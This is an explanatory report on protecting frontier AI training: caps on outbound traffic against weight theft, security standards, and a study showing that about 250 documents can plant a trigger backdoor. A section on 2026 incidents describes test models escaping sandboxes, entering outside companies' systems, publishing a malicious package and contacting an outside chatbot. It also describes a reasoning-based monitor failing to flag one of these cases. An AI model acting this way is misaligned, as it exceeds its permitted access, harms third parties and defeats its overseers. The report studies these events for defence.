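Some attackers will get past all of these defences, and a cap on outbound traffic limits what they can take. Suppose the weights occupy 2 terabytes and the only link out of the secure area carries 1 megabyte per second:

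(2 × 10^12 bytes) ÷ (10^6 bytes per second) = 2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 23 days

Over a 400-gigabit connection like the one at the Swiss supercomputing centre, the same transfer would take 40 seconds. The cap still leaves room for ordinary work, because 1 megabyte per second carries about 250,000 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes per token. A thief would have to share the link with that traffic, and running the link at full capacity for three weeks ought to attract attention.

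A thief could shorten the delay to under six days by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, probably with some loss of quality. The 140 gigabytes of Apertus would take about 39 hours. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

More seriously, 23 days may not be long enough to detect an intruder. According to IAPS, Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. To make the theft take two years, a developer would have to cut the cap to about 32 kilobytes per second, or roughly 8,000 tokens per second. That might be enough for a cluster that only trains a model, but not for one that answers questions from thousands of staff.

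The SL5 draft treats the cap on outgoing data as the last line of defence, meant to work even if nobody notices the theft. It puts the limit in hardware because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software limit. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure more than about most others. Some called output limits extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind, since a model that serves customers has to send out far more data than one in training.

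### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families and builds on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

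The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the draft is an overlay, an add-on that fills them in for AI. For example, one control requires an organisation to identify and authenticate certain devices before they connect, and the draft specifies AI chips with access to protected weights. Companies that already follow the catalogue can see what is new without learning another system. This first version covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

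The protected models stay in "weight enclaves", small networks within a larger network that has no outside connections. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot experiment interactively with the weights. Experiments that do not need the weights run on the larger network, under looser rules. The rooms follow the construction standards for American intelligence facilities, normally without windows, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Racks that process protected models need shielding that reduces the power of electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

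Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and enclaves may not connect directly over a network. Transfers too large for the outbound cap must travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, even when one company controls every site. The draft suggests a speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day by physical delivery.

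The draft expresses doubt that a private company can vet employees well enough without government help. It describes detecting malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker as a problem with no known reliable solution. It also leaves certification of a company's buildings to the company's own security officers, and raises the question of whether that provides meaningful assurance.

### Older standards and the NIST draft

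Data centres already follow many security standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, examines how well these standards fit a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It finds that they work well for their intended uses, but that none was designed for AI training.

Conventional security standards do not fully fit training clusters. Conventional security inspects traffic as it enters or leaves a building, but most of a training cluster's traffic runs between chips inside the building, at speeds that inspection equipment may be unable to handle. Each server also has a small management computer that lets administrators control it remotely, and an intruder who captures the network linking these computers could spread across the whole cluster. The standards give little guidance on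 protecting checkpoints and rarely cover electromagnetic emissions outside classified facilities. Buyers also have little leverage over the few companies that make AI chips. FAI recommends an overlay on an existing standard, like the one in the SL5 draft, and strict access controls wherever a company stores checkpoints.

NIST's initial public draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds the chips, the storage zone holds the data, the access zone handles outside connections, and administrators run everything from the management zone. These zones help show where a control belongs. For example, limits on outbound traffic, which the draft mentions for high-security centres, belong at the gateways in the access zone.

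The NIST draft covers a wider range of threats than RAND's list, including poisoned data, denial-of-service attacks and hardware failures. But it deals only with the computing environment, and leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and most of the supply chain to a related project. It is much less prescriptive than the SL5 draft. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the solutions the NIST draft discusses include confidential computing, continuous checks on users and devices, and human approval for critical steps such as putting a model into production. Guo and Tomlinson published the NIST draft on 27 July 2026, with comments due by 25 September.

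Article 55 of the AI Act is binding law, but these technical documents are not. The *Code of Practice* warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with that article. It also mentions RAND's report as guidance that signatories can compare their measures against, so European regulators may come to use RAND's levels as a reference point, although RAND says the levels are not a compliance regime.

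The NIST draft is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley points out that federal contracts have turned earlier NIST publications into requirements. A large developer could also bind itself, for example by promising SL3 in the framework it publishes under California's law.

### Why know-how needs separate rules

Most of these measures rely on the weights being a large file that few people need to read in full. Algorithmic know-how can be much smaller. A training trick that takes up 2 kilobytes of code would pass through the capped link in two thousandths of a second. Many more employees also need to know how a model works than need a copy of its weights. RAND left know-how out of its 2024 report partly for these two reasons.

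In their 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate scale of five "insight security levels". The first two mostly extend normal business practice, such as sharing information only with those who need it. The third adds formal classification of secrets, separate networks and a programme against insider threats. At the top two levels, which are meant to defend against capable state attackers, a company might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

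The framework does not specify which ideas deserve this treatment. Choosing is harder for ideas than for weights, because researchers make progress by discussing their methods, and restricting a method to a few colleagues prevents others from improving it. A company could reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and most of its methods at a much lower level.

### Cost, speed and doubtful benefit

Many people in the field object more to the research time these measures would take up than to their expense. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5, especially about measures that would make collaboration harder. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access. Others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Investigators responding to an intrusion may also need to stop the cluster. On the 4,096 GPUs that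 trained Apertus, a one-day stop would waste about 98,000 GPU-hours.

RAND's main reply is that restricted interfaces let many people use the weights without being able to copy them. The SL5 draft similarly aims to keep most experiments outside the enclaves. It also calls for companies to prepare their buildings and chips so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but not to work at that level now. Early preparation makes sense for physical infrastructure, since IAPS finds it simpler and cheaper to build security in than to add it later. It helps research culture less, because researchers would still face all the restrictions on their daily work at once.

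The benefit is harder to establish than the cost. RAND's levels are based on expert judgement, not on trials of defended data centres. Its scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Their views on defending against the most capable states ranged from SL3 being sufficient to no system ever being a serious obstacle. IAPS acknowledges that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

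The scores also date from 2024, and RAND warned that they could change. OpenAI's models have since escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw. This suggests that a small group with a capable model might now carry out attacks that once required a larger team.

In RAND's favour, its researchers found real cases of most of the attacks on their list and left out defences with little evidence behind them. The value of some measures also does not depend on anyone's forecast. A registry of copies will help against almost any thief, and the delay from an outbound cap can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The case for measures like these, and for SL2 and most of SL3, seems strong. It is weaker for the full SL5 package, because the costs are clear but the effect on the attackers it is meant to stop is largely a guess.

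Developers' reluctance to pay for the stricter measures is not good evidence against those measures. IAPS argues that companies tend to spend too little on security because part of the harm from a breach falls on national security and on other companies.

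## How is a training run protected against sabotage and malfunction?

A training cluster could meet RAND's highest security level and still produce a bad model. Encryption, guarded rooms and capped connections protect the weights from theft, but they don't reveal whether a checkpoint is faulty. The training data comes from outside the cluster, where someone may have altered it. Chips sometimes miscalculate without warning. A model that practises tasks with real tools can also do damage outside the cluster, even if its weights never leave.

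### How little poison is enough

Data poisoning works because developers train on text that strangers wrote. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large runs hard to poison. At a share of 0.1%, for example, an attacker would have needed to plant 15 billion tokens in the training data for Apertus.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random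 tokens. The backdoor was meant to be fairly harmless, making the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it took no more poisoned documents, and the 250 made up roughly 0.00016% of its training tokens. A plausible explanation is that the trigger appears nowhere else, so extra clean text doesn't teach the model to ignore it. Smaller experiments varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and the order in which the model saw them. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

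One person could write 250 web pages in a few days, but the pages must also end up in the training set, and filtering still helps keep them out. If a developer's filters removed 99% of the poisoned pages, the attacker would have to plant 25,000 for 250 to survive. The largest model in the study was also far smaller than a frontier model, and gibberish is easier to teach than a subtle behaviour such as writing insecure code on cue. The study is good evidence that size alone does not protect a model, but it does not reliably establish how much poisoned data a useful backdoor in a frontier model would require.

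### Provenance, signatures and repeatable runs

The basic defence is a provenance record, which lists where each piece of data came from, when the developer fetched it and how it was then processed. It usually includes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If a developer learns in June that someone took over a website in March, the record shows which files came from the site and which checkpoints were saved after the model trained on them. The hashes would also reveal an intruder's edits to the tokenised files on a shared file system. But they would not reveal text poisoned before the developer downloaded it, because the developer would have computed the hash from the poisoned version.

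Catching that text requires checking the content itself. A program can search for odd phrases that recur across unrelated sites, for near-identical documents, or for a source whose writing suddenly changes. This might well catch 250 pages that share one strange phrase. But a careful attacker would vary the wording and choose a trigger that looks ordinary, and the SL5 draft identifies no reliable way to detect that.

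Signing checkpoints makes tampering in storage detectable. When the training program saves a checkpoint, it computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. Before a restart, the program verifies the signature with the matching public key and does not load a file that fails. An insider who alters the stored weights can compute a new hash but cannot sign it if the secret key is kept on separate hardware. The signature can also cover the previous checkpoint's hash, the code version and the list of data files read since that checkpoint. This links every checkpoint back to the random numbers with which training began.

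A valid signature shows which system saved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the training was sound. Someone who controls the training program will get genuine signatures on a sabotaged model.

Repeating part of the run can catch that kind of interference. If the developer has recorded the code, the order of the data and the random seeds, a second machine can start from one checkpoint, train up to the next and compare the results. Repeating everything would double the bill, so a developer would have to sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and the developer repeats 10 of them, chosen at random. This adds 1% to the compute. If a saboteur interfered in 100 intervals, the chance of catching at least one is:

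1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the saboteur interferes only once, the chance of detection falls to 1%. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to expose sustained sabotage, or a contributor who keeps sending false results in a decentralised run, than to expose a single well-timed change.

Repeating a computation exactly is also hard, because rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Thousands of GPUs may add their results in a slightly different order each time, and the differences grow over many steps. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation. If they tolerate small differences instead, a saboteur can hide a small change among them.

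None of these methods helps much against poison in legitimately collected data. The hashes match, the signatures are valid, and a repeated run learns the same backdoor. The developer then has to find the backdoor by testing the finished model, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

### When chips fail

Most interruptions to a training run are malfunctions rather than attacks. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta attributed about 78% of the run's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs accounted for 148 of the interruptions, the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory for 72, and network switches and cables for 35. Automated systems handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required significant manual work. Meta still used more than 90% of the time for effective training.

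Llama 3's training run had one interruption for about every 51,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six years on a single GPU, so the individual chips were quite reliable. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes, compared with every three hours for Llama 3's cluster.

How much work a failure destroys depends on how often the program saves checkpoints. Saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after a crash, and saving too often wastes time on saving. A rule of thumb that John Young published in 1974 balances the two:

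best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If each save stops training for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves at Llama 3's failure rate is about 14 minutes. Saving and repeated work take up about 7% of the run. For the cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the best interval falls to five and a half minutes and the loss rises to about 18%, not counting restart time.

Large developers have therefore worked to make saves and restarts faster. A program can copy the checkpoint into other machines' memory and write it to disk while training continues. Operators can also keep spare machines ready to replace broken ones. In a 2025 paper on its training systems, ByteDance reported that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on productive training.

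A silent error, in which a chip returns a wrong number without any warning, is harder to detect than a crash. Meta traced six of the 419 interruptions to silent errors, but that counts only the ones it detected. Google estimated in its 2023 report on its Gemini models that such errors would affect training every week or two. GPUs combine their results at each step, so one chip's mistake can spread to every copy of the model. If the program then saves a checkpoint, restarting from it brings the error back. Developers who keep only the latest checkpoints may have no uncorrupted one to restart from.

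Doing every calculation twice would catch most of these errors but double the computation. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which can be checked more efficiently. Suppose a chip multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6). The correct answers are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the two rows first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the same column also gives 56. If the chip returned 37 instead of 39, the totals would not match. For large matrices, this check takes a small fraction of the original work.

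Rounding also limits the arithmetic check, because the program must accept totals that differ slightly, so a small error can pass as rounding. Google also tested idle machines for faults and repeated suspicious steps exactly to see which chip gave a different answer. Being able to repeat a run therefore helps against both sabotage and bad hardware. The arithmetic check is much weaker against sabotage, because an intruder who can change a result can also change the total.

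### Models that reached outside systems during tests

Developers let models run programs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and machines the programs can reach. Monitoring systems watch for attempts to leave the sandbox. In 2026, four leading developers each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had entered Hugging Face and four unnamed services. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates of the Meta and Google disclosures.

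| Developer | Stage | Disclosed in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing | 21 July | Models left an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face and four other services |
| Anthropic | Testing | 30 July, with a fourth case in September | Four Claude models entered outside systems after a setup mistake left them online |
| Anthropic | Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet |
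| Meta | Testing | 5 August | Muse entered another company's systems after a setup mistake |
| Google | Testing | 18 September | Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May |
| OpenAI | Training | September | An agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September |

Different things went wrong in these cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the British institute had deliberately given Claude internet access, so the problem was what the model did with it. In the Meta case and Anthropic's own four cases, someone had set up the test incorrectly. In OpenAI's July case, the models broke out of their sandbox. They were also running without their usual safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

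Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the first three cases, which staff found by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August. They then searched about 481 million records, including training records, and found no other cases of similar severity.

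In a later assessment, Anthropic said that one outside partner had built all four exercises. In each, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and was told that there was no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed under the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns from earlier points.

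Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept calling its surroundings a simulation. The company later withdrew that judgement. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly concluding that the replica was simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

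Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact. It missed the Mythos 5 case because it judged from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Another set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Developers should therefore not rely on a model's own account of what it is doing. They can also limit network access, which works regardless of how the model reasons.

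Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That seems right, so checking the connections before each test could have prevented them with little effort. OpenAI's July case is more worrying because a correct setup might not have prevented it.

### The September training incident and OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI had tightened its controls before the September incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The company had also begun to require stronger isolation, designed so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not by itself open a path to the internet. Automated monitors were to examine all reinforcement learning with tools on its stronger models.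 OpenAI said this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the monitored models use to generate output.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to find obscure information without internet access. It reached an outside chatbot and asked for help, sending a test question and then 18 requests, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The direct harm was slight compared with the July break-ins, but the company's safety argument for the run had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet.

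The monitors detected the behaviour and a member of staff acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff were unsure whether it should have, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Under the rules from August, they had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false or pause the run.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and most use of tools for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that the company had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That total came from a broad review of past activity, so it does not show how many cases occurred in training.

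OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It had previously kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and checking identities. When it set AI agents to attack those services, they found flaws in almost all of them that allowed limited internet access. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. These findings are a strong reason to remove connections altogether, since any that remain need defending. The likely drawback is that a model learning to search the web has to practise on stored pages, which may prepare it less well for the real internet.

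The other new measure is a central system for stopping jobs, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Each research job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with the central system whether the job may continue. If a monitor or a person has ordered a stop, the software refuses the request. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI put the check in this software because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs, which makes that code a poor place for a critical safeguard. If the central system fails, the software refuses all requests by default.

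Output stops within 35 seconds of the order. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. Detection and human judgement take much longer. OpenAI's August targets allowed 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to assess it, so a model could act for about an hour before anyone gave the order. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* notes that the system cannot prevent the attempt itself. It also would not undo a message already sent or a change already made on someone else's server. It does remove the specific weakness seen in September, when a run continued because the automatic stop had failed.

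### Which protections are compulsory

EU law requires adequate cybersecurity for systemic-risk models but specifies none of these protections. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions data poisoning, but the article applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and not to general-purpose models as such.

The *Code of Practice* is more specific on two points. Signatories agree to check training data for signs of tampering, and to sandbox models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model steals its own weights. The Code does not specify how thorough the data checks must be, so a simple search for duplicates might count. The sandboxes should also help keep models from entering other people's systems, which is what the 2026 disclosures mostly describe.

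The Code's listed measures do not include signed checkpoints, repeatable runs or checks for silent errors, although a signatory could use them to help show that its security is adequate. Under the American state acts, a large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. Signing checkpoints would be a natural method, but the developer may choose another.

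The lack of a rule probably does little harm in the case of ordinary hardware failures, because idle GPUs are expensive and developers already have a strong reason to recover quickly. They have less reason to find and fix a hidden backdoor or a small silent error, because the model still trains on schedule and much of the harm may fall on its users.

The Code also requires a signatory to send the AI Office an initial report within five days if its model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if it led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, so a slow search, such as the roughly seven months Anthropic took to find its January case, does not in itself break the deadline. As part of their wider dispute, the AI Office and the companies disagree about whether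 the duty covers a model still in testing.

OpenAI's ban on live internet access, its 35-second stop and its requirement for a "safety case" are the company's own rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an aspiration because the standards of aviation or nuclear power are so hard to match. Anthropic likewise chose to delay training its latest model by at least six weeks after it went public in November.

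Voluntary rules like these become enforceable in California if the developer writes them into its published framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to models released to the public, but only in some cases to models used internally. OpenAI has also said the internet ban will last until it considers its safeguards adequate, so the company decides when to lift the ban.

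## Must developers secure weights they plan to publish?

A developer that plans to publish its weights must still protect them until publication, unless the public can already download a more capable model. This rule is in Commitment 6, the security part of the *Code of Practice*, and applies to signatories that train systemic-risk models. A single strong release can therefore lift the duty from other companies.

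### Where the duty ends

Under Commitment 6, signatories apply the security measures to each model until they either publish its weights for download or securely delete them. The commitment also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download.

Both make sense as rules against theft. A thief gains nothing by stealing a file that is free online, and usually little by stealing a model weaker than one already available for free. But the exemption lifts all of Commitment 6, including sandboxes for models and checks for tampered training data. A model weaker than the best open model can still carry a backdoor or break into another company's systems. Exempt signatories must still assess their models' risks, apply suitable safety measures and report serious incidents, which closes part of this gap.

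Article 55 of the AI Act, the binding law behind the Code, contains neither the end point at publication nor the exemption for weaker models. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, would have to persuade the European Commission that "adequate" cybersecurity has the same limits. The clause in the American state acts covers only "unreleased" weights, so it also stops applying at publication, but the acts have no exemption for weaker models.

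### Three developers

Imagine three signatories, each training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. The strongest model that anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, according to a comparison by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Alder keeps its weights closed, and its model is stronger than K3.1 Pro. Alder has to protect every copy of the weights it keeps, even after it stops selling access to the model. The duty ends only if Alder deletes or publishes the weights, or if someone else releases a better open model.

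Birch plans to publish a model weaker than K3.1 Pro. Commitment 6 does not apply to that model at any stage of training, whether or not Birch publishes the weights.

Cedar plans to publish a model stronger than K3.1 Pro, but until the upload it must protect the weights to the same standard as Alder, including with a registry of copies, encryption and restricted access. If pre-training takes three months, post-training two and testing one, this duty lasts up to six months.

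When Cedar publishes a version, its duty to secure that version ends. Weaker checkpoints from the same run become exempt on the same day, because anyone can now download a stronger one. But Cedar may also hold an even stronger, unpublished version, such as one given extra training in hacking for safety tests. On the most natural reading, Cedar must keep protecting that version.

### How one release exempts others

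Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, shows how quickly the baseline can move. Moonshot launched it through its own online service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, as a countdown on Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page had promised. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Fortune (2026) described it at launch as the largest open-weight language model available. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

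Suppose a signatory had finished a model in early July that was better than every open model of the time but worse than K3. The company would have had to protect it under Commitment 6 until 27 July, when K3 became available to download and the model became exempt. K3's launch 11 days earlier would not have exempted the model, because customers could use K3 but not download it.

The exemption does not depend on who published the stronger model, in which country or under what licence. K3's licence is not fully open: TechInformed reports that some companies selling access to the model must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that large products built on K3 must display its branding. Neither condition matters for Commitment 6, which depends only on whether the public can download the weights. The publisher need not have signed the Code or assessed the model's risks, so a company that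 hasn't signed can reduce the signatories' duties.

Such changes come often. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 100 days after those of K3. Raschka measured how far open models trail closed ones by checking when a closed model had first reached the general test score of each major open release. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model in December, was 175 days behind. If these gaps persist, a closed model that leads today could lose its protection under the Code within a few months.

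The exemption is defensible if the aim is to concentrate security where a theft would make a difference. Guarding the world's fifth-best hacking model does little for public safety if the fourth-best is free to download. But the exemption takes no account of a model's size or running cost. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* points out that K3 needs a server with many GPUs, and a criminal might prefer a slightly weaker model that runs on one machine. A company with a valuable closed model will usually protect it for commercial reasons anyway, but an open developer has less reason to do so.

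### What counts as "inferior"?

The Code does not define the word. This causes trouble because models' abilities are uneven, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. Kimi K3, for example, scored close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks but trailed far behind them in mathematics and hacking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

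The hacking results come from a joint test by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They gave K3 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. The two institutes called their results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because the number of tests was small.

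Suppose Cedar's model scores slightly below K3.1 Pro on general tests but can write working attacks that no open model can. An exemption based on general scores would cover it. For example, the well-known Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists no tests dedicated to hacking or weapons.

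Raschka's figures use a related index from the same company. K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so the earlier Claude Fable 5 must have scored lower. If this index were the standard, Anthropic could have stopped applying Commitment 6 to Fable 5 on 4 November, less than five months after launching it, even if Fable 5 were much better than K3.1 Pro at hacking.

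The Code sets out a stricter comparison for another purpose. Signatories can skip some evaluations of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the older one, within a negligible margin of error, on tests of general ability and of each relevant dangerous ability. The signatory must also know the older model well and leave a wide margin for uncertainty. Commitment 6 has none of these conditions. A company could argue that the omission was deliberate, while a regulator could argue that the same approach should apply there too.

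The regulator would have the better argument. Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories are to interpret every commitment in light of the goal of reducing systemic risk. A thief who stole Cedar's model would gain a dangerous ability that no downloadable model offers, which is what Commitment 6 is meant to prevent. "Inferior" should therefore mean weaker in every dangerous skill the Code lists, including hacking, weapons development and manipulation. It can hardly mean weaker in everything, because a model could then lose the exemption for being better at a harmless skill, such as speaking Swiss German.

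The Code compares one model version with only one other at a time, so it can require more security than its purpose seems to need. Suppose a model is worse than K3.1 Pro at hacking but better at biology, and worse than a different open model at biology but better at hacking. The model is not exempt, because no single downloadable model beats it at both skills. Yet a thief would gain little by stealing it, since he could download both of the others.

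Measurement error also matters when two models are close. On Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers, K3 led the same company's newer K3.1 Pro overall by 1,488 points to 1,483 in late November, a difference within the margin of error. K3.1 Pro led in building web pages by 1,683 to 1,658, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), so the newer model was "inferior" only on the overall list. These votes measure what users like, and a security team should not rely on them.

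The AI Office and the signatories could agree on a common test. They met on 17 July 2026 to discuss how to apply the safety and security chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Until they agree on a test, a cautious signatory would claim the exemption only when its model is clearly less capable than a single open model in every dangerous skill.

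### Can a developer know before training ends?

A checkpoint from the first days of training can barely write a sentence, so it is inferior to K3.1 Pro by any measure. Later in the same run, the model may overtake K3.1 Pro. Read literally, the exemption covers the early checkpoints and ends on the day this happens. No company can vet its staff and rebuild its access controls in a day, and an intruder could already have got in while the exemption applied.

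Smaller trial runs let developers forecast fairly well how accurately a large model will predict text, but they predict specific skills less reliably. Post-training can also add abilities quickly and late in development. Developers therefore need to check their forecasts by testing the actual model as it trains.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which developers can copy freely. It proposes light, possibly automated tests at set points, such as each doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) and the end of each post-training phase. For a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, tests at each doubling would fall at 5 × 10^24, at 10^25 and at the end, so half of the run's compute would be used between the last two tests. A developer close to the threshold should test more often.

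The threshold for exemption also moves as stronger open-weight models are published. A three-month run that began the day after K3's release would have ended about a week before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. A model slightly better than K3 might have needed protection for only that week before becoming exempt, though the developer could not have counted on this in July.

Leaving a leading model unprotected is a much worse mistake than protecting one unnecessarily, because the developer may permanently lose control of it, while unnecessary protection only wastes some money and time. It is therefore safer to plan security around the finished model's forecast capabilities, and to have the main measures working before the first checkpoint that could rival the best open model.

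METR's sample calls for strong security if a developer has a model that can "match or exceed the capabilities of all open-weight models". This is the same rule as the Code's if capability is measured on a single scale, but it may differ for models that are stronger in some skills than in others. For example, Cedar's model beats K3.1 Pro at hacking but does not match it in general ability, so a reader could conclude that the sample does not require Cedar to protect it. A developer that copies the sample should add that a lead in any one dangerous skill is enough to require protection.

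### Why guard something that will soon be public?

A developer that plans to publish its weights may change its mind. Signatories agree to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they cannot judge this before testing it. METR's sample framework rules out open release for a model that gives non-experts expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. If a developer finds this ability in the last month of testing, but someone has already copied the weights, it can no longer keep them private.

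Testing also takes time. The Code treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, but K3 was on Moonshot's service for 11 days before its weights were released. The British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July, four days before the release. Moonshot may have tested K3 well before the launch, but outsiders had very little time to test it.

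A plan to publish makes tampering more serious, because an insider who alters the final file just before the upload affects everyone who downloads it. Thieves can also spread altered copies of a model before its release, when users have no official version to compare them with. Protections against theft and tampering overlap, since both depend on knowing who can open and change the files.

A thief also gains a head start. Someone who copied Cedar's last pre-training checkpoint would have it three months before the public, which is about as long as K3's lag behind the closed frontier. During those months, attackers could use the model to look for software flaws while most defenders had no access to it.

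Open developers can reasonably object that security takes money and staff time, and the Code doesn't estimate the cost of its measures. As a rough estimate, a training run at the EU threshold that used GPUs as efficiently as the Swiss model Apertus did would take about 10 million GPU-hours, or $20 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Five security engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each would add $1 million, or 5%. Hiring testers to attack the systems, background checks and slower research would add more. A company that can pay for such a run can probably afford this, but a university project with donated computing time might not have the cash.

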